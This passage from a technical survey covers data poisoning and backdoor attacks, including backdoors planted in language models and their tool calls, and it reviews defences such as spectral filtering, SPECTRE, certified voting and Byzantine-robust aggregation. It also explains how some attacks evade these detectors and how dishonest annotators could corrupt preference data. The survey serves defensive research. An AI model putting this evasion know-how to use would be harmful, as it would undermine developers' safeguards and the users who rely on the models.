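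Some attacks on the largest model still succeeded with 0.0005% of the tokens poisoned. That is 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. But all three models trained on the same amount of text, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned tokens from the effect of their share of the training data. It also does not show whether attack success keeps rising beyond 4 billion parameters, although Hu and colleagues warn that it may.

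An attacker must also get the documents into the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) follows planted text from web pages through crawling and dataset preparation to the trained model. It notes that earlier work had concentrated on sources such as Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067% of the documents in a modern training set. A developer's filters may discard planted text, but if a few hundred documents are enough to poison a model, the filters have to discard nearly all of it. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a survey of web security, still describes preventing poisoning in large language models as an open challenge, partly because attackers can make poisoned data resemble legitimate data.

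Some defences check a model's behaviour instead of its training data. *SilentCall* proposes a cascade of detectors for tool calls. On about 10,000 cases, the cascade caught every malicious call, wrongly flagged 1.73% of the harmless ones, and delayed each call by about half a second on average. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 harmless calls a day would set off about 17 false alarms a day. These figures describe the backdoors in that study, and an attacker who knows the detectors may be able to evade them.

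### Filtering what the network has learned

The theory's main contribution to finding backdoors is the idea of looking for a direction of excess variance. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, applied it to image classifiers. They did not filter the images themselves but the network's representations of them, which are the lists of numbers that a late layer computes. Their method has four steps:

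1. Train the network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each class, collect the representations of the training images with that label, and subtract their mean.
3. Find the top eigenvector of these representations, and score each image by its squared distance from the mean along it.
4. Delete the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones, and train a new network on the rest.

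This amounts to one round of the filter in each class. It works better on representations than on pixels because the network learns to amplify a trigger that reliably predicts a label. This moves the representations of poisoned images away from those of genuine ones.

Tran and colleagues prove that the top eigenvector separates the poisoned examples in a class from the clean ones if each group has variance at most σ² in every direction and the group means are at least σ√(6/ε) apart, where ε is the poisoned share of the class. The required gap is about 11σ for ε = 0.05 and about 110σ for ε = 0.0005. The theorem does not guarantee that the network produces such a gap.

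They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. An attack with 250 poisoned images made the network misclassify about 90% of triggered images, while its accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 92–93%. The poison left a clear trace in the representations. In two examples, the largest singular value, which measures spread along the top direction, was 35% and 85% higher than in the clean class, while the second largest was only 8% and 16% higher.

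The filter removed many, and often all, of the poisoned images. After retraining, the error rate on triggered images was within one percentage point of a clean network's. The same method failed when applied to raw pixels. Tran and colleagues also tried robust training methods designed to protect average accuracy, but these did not reliably find the poisoned images.

The filter can fail when clean images vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the clean representations have variance 100 along one direction and 1 along another, v, and that 5% of the images are poisoned and lie 8 units from the clean mean along v. The poisoned images raise the variance along v to about 4. The top eigenvector of the covariance still points along the first direction, so the filter deletes clean images that are unusual in that direction.

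Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, deal with this by robustly estimating the mean and covariance of the clean representations, then using the estimate to rescale all the representations so that the clean variance is about 1 in every direction. A variance of 4 along v then stands out. This applies the earlier remedy for unknown covariance to a network's learned representations. They report that SPECTRE completely removed the backdoor whenever one of their benchmark attacks had succeeded, including cases where earlier methods could not have found the poison. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* later gave a theoretical justification for this kind of filtering, but only in a simplified setting.

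The filter's guarantee for estimating means does not extend to either method. A filter can miss outliers close to genuine points without doing much harm to the estimated mean, but a poisoned image with an ordinary-looking representation can still train the network to respond to the trigger. The images that the filter misses may therefore be enough to preserve the backdoor.

### When the poison does not stand out

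Both methods assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned and genuine examples lie apart in the network's representations. Attacks that violate this assumption soon appeared. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports tests that applied the spectral filter only to the class containing 100 poisoned images and allowed it to flag 135. For most pairs of classes, the filter found none of the poisoned images, and at best it found almost half. The poisoned images were barely separated from the genuine ones in the target class.

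*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) retested spectral signatures on eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and SPECTRE on six of them. The table shows four of the six attacks tested against both defences. Each figure is the accuracy on images that carry the trigger, after the defence removes suspicious images and the network is retrained. Full protection would mean about 86%, the accuracy on ordinary images.

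| Labels of the poisoned images | Poisoned share | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1.5% | 20% | 31% | 20% |
| Wrong (a second attack) | 1.5% | 50% | 78% | 45% |
| Correct | 5% | 42% | 86% | 51% |
| Correct (a weaker attack) | 10% | 52% | 72% | 52% |

Spectral signatures worked fully in only some of the tests, and SPECTRE often made no difference. These results are much worse than the ones originally published for the two methods, but the settings also differed. Tran and colleagues used 250 poisoned images, whereas Khaddaj and colleagues poisoned 1.5% or 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set, which is 750 or 2,500 images. Khaddaj and colleagues also used a different network and wrote their own version of the spectral filter. The retest shows that the methods' success depends on the attack and the setting, but because of these differences it doesn't refute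 the earlier experiments.

Newer comparisons show the same unevenness. In a table in *RPP* (2026), the spectral filter finds 93.1% of the poisoned images in BadNets, an early, simple attack, and wrongly flags 5.6% of the genuine ones. Against Narcissus, a later attack, it finds 12.1% and wrongly flags 8.5%, little better than picking images at random. ASSET, another defence in the table, finds 92.1% of the Narcissus images but only 52.9% of those from the Sleeper Agent attack.

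SPECTRE has also performed poorly in some tests. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on distillation, which condenses a dataset into a few artificial examples. SPECTRE separated the poisoned examples on a set of house-number images but not on CIFAR-10. On a third set, STL10, its detection accuracy never exceeded 50%. The researchers had adapted SPECTRE to search only the target class, so these results are weaker evidence about its performance on ordinary training sets.

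Other defences rely on how quickly a network learns poisoned examples. According to *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), networks usually learn poisoned examples more easily than genuine ones, so the examples with the lowest loss are mostly poisoned. But some genuine examples have an equally low loss, so no fixed threshold separates the two groups exactly. The paper's method therefore starts from a subset with a high proportion of poisoned examples, trains a model to learn the backdoor especially well, and uses that model to find the remaining poisoned examples.

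TORRENT and other robust regression methods do the opposite and trust the points with the smallest errors. Both rules can be right, because the attacks differ. Points added to ruin a predictor contradict the clean data, so the predictor fits them badly, whereas points added to plant a backdoor follow an easy pattern of their own. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect cannot tell from the loss alone whether to keep or delete a point.

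### Planted triggers and natural features

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that such failures are unavoidable in general, because a planted trigger can be identical to a naturally occurring feature. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels correct. A classifier trained on the altered dataset tended to label any picture with a hat as a cat. The dataset looked plausible, since cats with hats could also appear in an unaltered collection of photographs.

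An attacker may not have to change the training data. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a classifier trained on the original ImageNet label it "tennis ball". On CIFAR-10, adding antlers to images of other animals makes a network more likely to classify them as deer.

In both cases, a pattern in a minority of the training images controls the prediction, and we cannot tell from the data whether an attacker put it there. The same problem arose with the 400 genuine records that a filter wrongly classified as outliers.

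The argument shows that every detection method needs an assumption about the clean data or the attack, but it does not rule out detection in practice. A defender can reasonably assume, for example, that clean text does not contain a random string of symbols that always precedes gibberish. A similar assumption is harder to justify for the file paths in the experiments of Hu and colleagues, because real documents contain many rules about what to do with particular files. A defender can also use information from outside the data, such as where a document came from and when it appeared.

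Khaddaj and colleagues prefer to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature is strong if adding one more training example that has it greatly changes the model's output on other examples with the same feature. They reason that a natural feature stronger than the planted trigger would make a better backdoor, so the defence would be right to flag it first.

To measure strength, they trained 100,000 small networks for each experiment on random parts of the training data. From these they estimated how much each training image affects the prediction on every other image, and searched for a group of images that strongly support one another. They prove that an exact search would identify the poisoned images if the assumption holds and the estimates are accurate enough, but they used an approximate search.

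Deleting the 10% of images with the highest scores (20% in one test) left accuracy on triggered images between 83% and 85% in all eight tests. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. The assumption failed at first in one test, because there was so much poison that half of the training data already contained enough to install the backdoor. Adding one more poisoned image changed nothing, so the trigger appeared to have no strength. Using smaller random parts of the training data solved the problem.

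The method is a useful demonstration, but it requires training 100,000 networks, which is feasible only for small models. The preferred assumption also causes a practical problem when a strong natural feature is one the user wants the model to learn, such as the appearance of a rare breed of dog. Deleting the images that support that feature makes the model worse at recognising the breed.

All these methods inspect training data, so they do not help if the attacker trains the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor in a model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one. Using the backdoor requires a secret key. Checking that the trainer ran the correct algorithm is not enough, because the trainer can hide the backdoor in the algorithm's random choices. This attacker is more powerful than one who can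 only alter data.

### Votes among separately trained models

A certified defence proves that a given prediction would have been the same without the attack, provided the attacker altered no more than a stated number of training points. It does not need to identify which points were poisoned. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains such a guarantee by splitting the training data into separate parts, training one model on each part, and taking a vote among their predictions.

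A fixed rule assigns each data point to a part based only on the point itself, so inserting or deleting a point affects only one model. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the winning class to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two votes.

Suppose 250 models classify an image, with 150 votes for "dog", 60 for "cat" and 40 for other classes. "Dog" leads by 90 votes, so an attacker would have to change about 45 models to produce a tie. Each insertion or deletion affects at most one model, so about 45 of them cannot change the prediction. Replacing a point counts as one deletion and one insertion, which may affect two models, so the prediction is safe against at least 22 arbitrary replacements.

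Unlike the bounds on average error, this guarantee applies to each input separately, including inputs with a trigger, and the user can read its strength from the votes. It holds for any distribution of the clean data, even if the attacker sees all the data first. The user only has to assume a limit on the number of altered points.

Researchers summarise such guarantees over a test set with certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the models classify correctly with a large enough lead. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images, about 0.8% of the 60,000 training images. On CIFAR-10, they could do so against only nine insertions, or 0.018% of the training set, while the backdoor that Tran and colleagues planted in that dataset used 250 images.

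Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) obtained somewhat stronger guarantees in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*. They split the data into smaller parts and trained each model on several of them, so the training sets overlapped. At the same accuracy on clean data, this raised the share of test images they could certify by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB, a set of traffic signs. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes voting methods as the state of the art in certified protection against general poisoning and evaluates them on a larger dataset, a version of ImageNet with smaller images.

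*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that the certificates assume a single poisoned point is enough to control the model trained on its part of the data. A real attack may need many points to do that, so the vote can be safer than its certificate indicates.

The main drawback is that each model trains on very little data. With CIFAR-10 split into 250 parts, each model trains on only 200 images, or about 20 per class. Training all the models processes about as many examples as training one model on the full dataset, but every prediction requires running 250 models.

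Khaddaj and colleagues argue that the underlying cause of this loss of accuracy is that many features a good classifier needs occur in only a few training examples. If 100 images show a rare breed of dog, at most 100 of the 250 models see one. Those models are too few to form a majority, so the vote will often get the breed wrong. The same limit prevents 45 poisoned images from deciding the vote. A method that stops any small group of examples from deciding a prediction therefore also stops the model from learning features that appear in only a few examples.

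This approach currently looks impractical for language models. Certifying a prediction against 250 inserted documents would take at least 501 models, and with 501, all of them would have to agree on every word. If they split the 260 billion tokens that Souly and colleagues used for their largest models, each would get about 520 million. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion.

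## What changes when many parties supply the data?

When many parties train a model together, an attacker can send any gradient, whereas an attacker who can only alter training documents is limited to the gradients those documents produce. In federated learning, a server sends the current model to m participants, such as phones or hospitals. Each participant computes an update from its own n data points, and the server averages the updates, applies the average to the model and repeats the process. The server cannot inspect the data because they stay with the participants.

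Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it sends arbitrary messages, whether through malice or malfunction. In the usual threat model, a fraction ε of the participants can be Byzantine, and they can know the whole system and coordinate. This is strong contamination with participants in place of data points, so the server needs to combine their messages with a robust rule instead of a plain average.

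### Simple rules and spectral rules

Krum, an early rule, returns the received gradient with the smallest total squared distance to its nearest neighbours, counting slightly fewer neighbours than there are honest participants. Returning a single gradient limits accuracy even without an attack, because an honest gradient typically lies about √d standard deviations from the mean. Other simple rules take the median or trimmed mean of each coordinate separately.

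Spectral rules look for directions of excess variance, as the filter does. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares them with the coordinate-wise rules. It assumes that all honest participants draw their data from the same distribution and that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that its upward curvature never falls below a fixed positive value. The table gives the part of the error due to corruption, omitting constants and logarithms, when the gradient of one data point has variance at most 1 in every direction. The example has ε = 0.05, a million parameters and 1,000 data points per participant.

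| Rule | Error from corruption | Example | Breakdown point | Server's cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | √(εd/n) | 7.1 | 1/2 | md |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | √(εd/n) | 7.1 | 1/2 | md |
| Filter | √(ε/n) | 0.007 | 1/2 | εm²d³ |
| Gradual reweighting | √(ε/n) | 0.007 | 1/3 | (m + d³)d |

No rule can improve on the order √(ε/n). Some earlier bounds for simple rules appear to match it because they measure the spread of the gradients by their total variance over all coordinates. For a d-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, the square root of that total is √d, so these bounds still depend on dimension through the total variance.

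Krum is not in this comparison. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) point out a mistake in its original analysis in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. They also prove a bound for a modified version that first averages the gradients in small random groups. For ε below 1/4, the modified version's error is at most of order √ε times the typical distance between two honest gradients. That distance grows with √d when the variance is the same in every direction, so this bound is no better than the median's. The computation Krum needs also grows with m², because it compares every pair of gradients.

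### Small deviations in many coordinates

The √d difference matters in practice. In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) used small, coordinated changes to many parameters to defeat Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan, which combines the two. With 20% of participants corrupt, they cut the accuracy of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 by 50%. The attackers needed to see only the corrupt participants' own data.

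A shift of half a standard deviation looks ordinary in any one coordinate. If the attackers shift a million coordinates this way, the false gradients move 0.5 × √1,000,000 = 500 standard deviations in total. Krum does not detect this either, because honest gradients are typically even farther from the mean, at about 1,000 standard deviations. But the false gradients are all shifted in the same direction, along which honest gradients vary by only about one standard deviation, so a spectral rule that examines all the coordinates together would find them easily.

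Examining all the coordinates together is computationally demanding. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, note that practical versions of the spectral rules therefore split the coordinates into chunks of, say, 1,000 and process each chunk separately. An adversary can then cause the largest permitted error in every chunk. With a million parameters there are 1,000 chunks, and the total error can be √1,000 ≈ 32 times the error in one. In several of their tests with 20% corrupt participants, this attack reduced accuracy from over 80% to below 10%, whereas earlier attacks had reduced it by less than five percentage points.

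Choudhary and colleagues consider this computational bottleneck fundamental, since the best exact methods for finding the top eigenvector take about d³ operations. They also mention approximate methods that take about m²d. For 50 participants and a million parameters, d³ is 10¹⁸ but m²d is only 2.5 billion, so a server with few participants doesn't have to use chunks. Zhu and colleagues note that the nearly linear-time methods described earlier would take only about md operations. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) proposes a randomised rule that also takes on the order of md operations. The rule stops when the top eigenvalue changes little from one round to the next, so the server doesn't need to know the honest variance in advance. The attack on chunks therefore shows a weakness in using chunks to save computation, and the bound for the full method still holds.

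That bound is less useful when there are few participants. With 50 participants and a million parameters, chance alone raises the top eigenvalue of the honest gradients from 1 to about 20,000. An attacker who controls 20% of the participants can hide within this variance and shift the average by about √(0.2 × 20,000) ≈ 63, instead of √0.2 ≈ 0.45. With so little data, the honest average is already off by about 141, which is more than the attack adds.

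Participants can reduce this noise by using more data per update or by sending a running average of their recent gradients. Karimireddy and colleagues use running averages to defend against attacks that add a small, consistent bias in every round.

### Honest disagreement

More data does not reduce the differences between honest participants whose data come from different distributions. A children's hospital and a hospital for the elderly will send different gradients no matter how many patients each has.

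Simple rules can fail on such data even without an attack. Suppose just over half of the participants hold the value 1 and the rest hold −1. The mean is about 0, but Krum and the median return 1. Karimireddy and colleagues showed this problem on MNIST by giving different participants different digits. In one test, all 20 participants were honest, but some digits were much rarer than others. In another, the digits were equally common, but five of the 25 participants were Byzantine and copied an honest participant. The table gives accuracy on test images.

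| Rule | All honest, rare digits | Five copy one participant | Same attack, averaging in pairs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 98.8% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Centred clipping starts from a guess at the mean and limits how far each gradient can pull the result away from it. The last column shows the effect of bucketing, which first averages the gradients in random groups. As with the median-of-means, larger groups reduce the variance between honest inputs but can raise the corrupted share. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that the variance falls only on average, so in some rounds an unlucky grouping may not reduce it at all. The paper proposes replacing each gradient with an average of its nearest neighbours instead,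 which gave consistently lower error in its experiments.

### An error that more data cannot remove

Better rules help, but differences among honest participants limit what any rule can achieve. Let ζ² be the average squared distance between an honest participant's gradient and the mean of the honest gradients. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a final gradient smaller than about ζ√ε/2, no matter how much data each participant has or how long training lasts.

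Their proof compares two situations that look identical to the server. The model has one parameter, x. A fraction 1 − ε of the participants have the loss x²/2, minimized at x = 0. The others report the loss x²/2 − (ζ/√ε)x, minimized at x = ζ/√ε.

- If everyone is honest, the average loss is x²/2 − ζ√ε x, and the best answer is x = ζ√ε.
- If the second group is lying, only the first group's loss counts, and the best answer is x = 0.

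For ε = 0.05 and ζ = 1, the second group requires x = 4.47, and the two correct answers are 0.224 and 0. Any algorithm must give the same output in both situations, so its output is at least 0.112 from the correct answer in one of them.

When all honest participants have the same distribution, the corruption error √(ε/n) falls to 0.002 at n = 10,000. When their distributions differ, the lower bound stays at 0.112 however large n is, because each participant already reports its own loss exactly. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training with a suitable robust rule reaches an error of order ζ√ε, which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

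They found one exception to this limit. If some setting of the parameters is ideal for every honest participant, all honest gradients shrink to zero as training approaches it. The honest gradients then differ less from one another, which makes malicious gradients harder to disguise. If the disagreement shrinks in proportion to the average gradient, and ε is small enough relative to that proportion, training converges to a point where the average honest gradient is zero. Karimireddy and colleagues expect this of models with enough parameters to fit everyone's data. The two groups in the proof have no such setting, because their ideal values for the same parameter differ.

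### Does this make large models impossible to secure?

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) argues that bounds of this kind rule out models that are both highly accurate and secure. The argument relies on large language models having enormous numbers of parameters, learning from users who differ greatly, and needing more text than trusted sources can supply.

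Their theorem on poisoning uses another pair of indistinguishable situations. Each participant sends a vector of length at most Δ. A fraction 1 − ε of them send the same vector of length Δ, and the rest send its opposite. If the smaller group is Byzantine, the honest mean is the majority's vector. If the Byzantine participants are instead part of the majority, the smaller group is honest, and the honest mean lies 2Δε/(1 − ε) closer to the smaller group's vector. Any algorithm receives the same vectors in both cases, so its error is at least Δε/(1 − ε) in one of them.

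This bound depends on the number of parameters d only through Δ, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume grows like √d. With a trillion parameters, Δ is then a million, and if one user in a thousand is malicious, the error is at least about 1,000.

This step combines two different kinds of spread. Gradients whose coordinates vary independently with variance 1 lie about √d from their mean, scattered over all directions, whereas in the proof all of the disagreement lies along one line. When the smaller group is honest, the variance along that line is about 0.001 × (2,000,000)² = 4 billion. With independent coordinates and a billion participants, the top eigenvalue would be only about 1,060, and a spectral rule could limit the error from corruption to about √(0.001 × 1,060) ≈ 1. High dimension alone does not produce an error of 1,000, because that error requires one honest user in a thousand to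 disagree with everyone else, in the same direction, by twice the length of a typical gradient.

The premise that users disagree is more convincing. Different people complete "the greatest tennis player of all time is" with different names, and no model given only those words can satisfy them all, however many parameters it has. Groups of users share languages and opinions, so some of their disagreement probably lies in common directions. The size of the unavoidable error depends on how large this shared disagreement is, but the argument is supported by examples rather than measurements of gradients. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that learning can be made secure if most users are honest and each supplies enough data from the same distribution.

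They estimate that, among potentially trusted sources, English Wikipedia has 4 billion words and all books together have about 10¹³, whereas a billion people writing 300 words a day produce 10¹⁵ in a decade. They also consider many books untrustworthy. Still, the 13-billion-parameter models in the poisoning experiments described earlier trained on 260 billion tokens, less than 3% of the estimated total for books. A developer could train a model of that size on selected books, unless the model needs recent or conversational text. A much larger model would need a larger share of the books.

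The proof also assumes that attackers can send any vector, while someone who posts text online controls gradients only indirectly. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a proof that the two kinds of attack are equally harmful for personalised linear and logistic regression. This second proof relies on convexity, so it does not cover neural networks.

The theorem of El-Mhamdi and colleagues does not show that large models cannot be secured, because it applies to an algorithm that knows nothing about the participants except the vectors they send. A developer can also use the origin of the data, a trusted sample, or limits on how much each source contributes. Because the bound is proportional to ε for a given Δ, any measure that keeps malicious sources out also lowers the unavoidable error. The theorem is therefore a good argument for controlling who supplies the data, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend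 ways to do so, including certified data providers and digital proof that each account belongs to one real person. Such control is difficult, however. By their count, Facebook removed 6 billion fake accounts in 2019, and certification would not stop real people from repeating propaganda.

### Sources with different reliability

A server that knows something about its sources can do better than assume the same ε for all of them. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* studies data in which each point i has its own known probability λᵢ of being corrupted. For d-dimensional Gaussian data with identity covariance, the squared error is at most of order

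min over t of (d/N(t) + t²),

where N(t) is the number of points with λᵢ ≤ t. The estimator discards every point with a rate above t and treats the rest as if they all had rate t. Raising t adds data, which reduces the first term, but increases the error from corruption.

Suppose three sources supply data in d = 100 dimensions. A hospital has 10,000 records with a corruption rate of 1%, an app has a million at 5%, and a website has a billion at 20%.

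| Sources used | Sampling term | Corruption term | Error (square root of the sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.10 |
| Hospital and app | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| All three | almost 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Adding the app's data halves the error, but adding the website's data quadruples it. This estimator does better without the website's records, however many there are.

No estimator improves on this upper bound by more than a constant factor for one-dimensional Gaussians, or for data confined to a ball in any dimension (with 1/N(t) in place of d/N(t)). For Gaussians in d dimensions, the proven lower bound on the squared error is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of √d, or 10 in this example, so a better estimator might still extract something useful from the unreliable sources. The same upper bound and gap apply to linear regression.

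The server needs to know the rates only to within a constant factor, and the paper suggests estimating them from past performance. An adversary can exploit this by supplying good data until the server trusts it, then sending bad data. The model also assumes that points are corrupted independently, but someone who takes over a hospital's account can corrupt all of its records at once.

### Dishonest annotators

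Developers also collect judgments from many people to teach language models which answers to prefer. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest that this work may most need a large, secure database of reliable human judgments, which it lacks. Typically, an annotator sees two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a score and sets the probability of choosing A to 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is A's score minus B's. Training estimates the scores from the annotators' choices.

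Suppose all honest annotators follow the same scores and a share ε of the votes on a pair are dishonest. If A receives a share q of a very large number of votes, its true share among honest annotators could be anything from (q − ε)/(1 − ε) to q/(1 − ε). For ε = 0.05:

- If A receives 50% of the votes, its honest share is between 47.4% and 52.6%, and g is between −0.1 and 0.1.
- If A receives 94%, its honest share is between 93.7% and 98.9%, and g is between 2.7 and 4.5.

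The dishonest votes can reverse a close preference, but they distort the scores most when honest annotators nearly agree. At 95%, g has no upper limit because the honest annotators could be unanimous.

In practice, each pair receives only a few votes, so developers train a model to predict scores from features of the answers. If the score is a weighted sum of features, training the model is logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. Sever's guarantee for the logistic loss then applies if the comparisons meet its conditions. Its bound is of order ε^(1/4), which is 0.47 for ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is a weak guarantee, because a model that gives every answer the same score has a loss of only 0.69. The guarantee is weaker still for neural networks, which most developers use to predict the scores.

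In these bounds, ε is the share of corrupted comparisons, not the share of dishonest annotators. If 1% of the annotators are dishonest but provide 10% of the labels, ε is 10%. Limiting how many labels each person can provide prevents this, as long as one person cannot open many accounts.

The bounds also assume that honest annotators' scores differ only by chance. If 5% of annotators consistently prefer answers that the others reject, they may be attackers or people from another culture, and a developer cannot tell which from their votes alone. The developer can include questions with known answers to estimate each annotator's reliability, but attackers can answer those correctly and lie on the rest.
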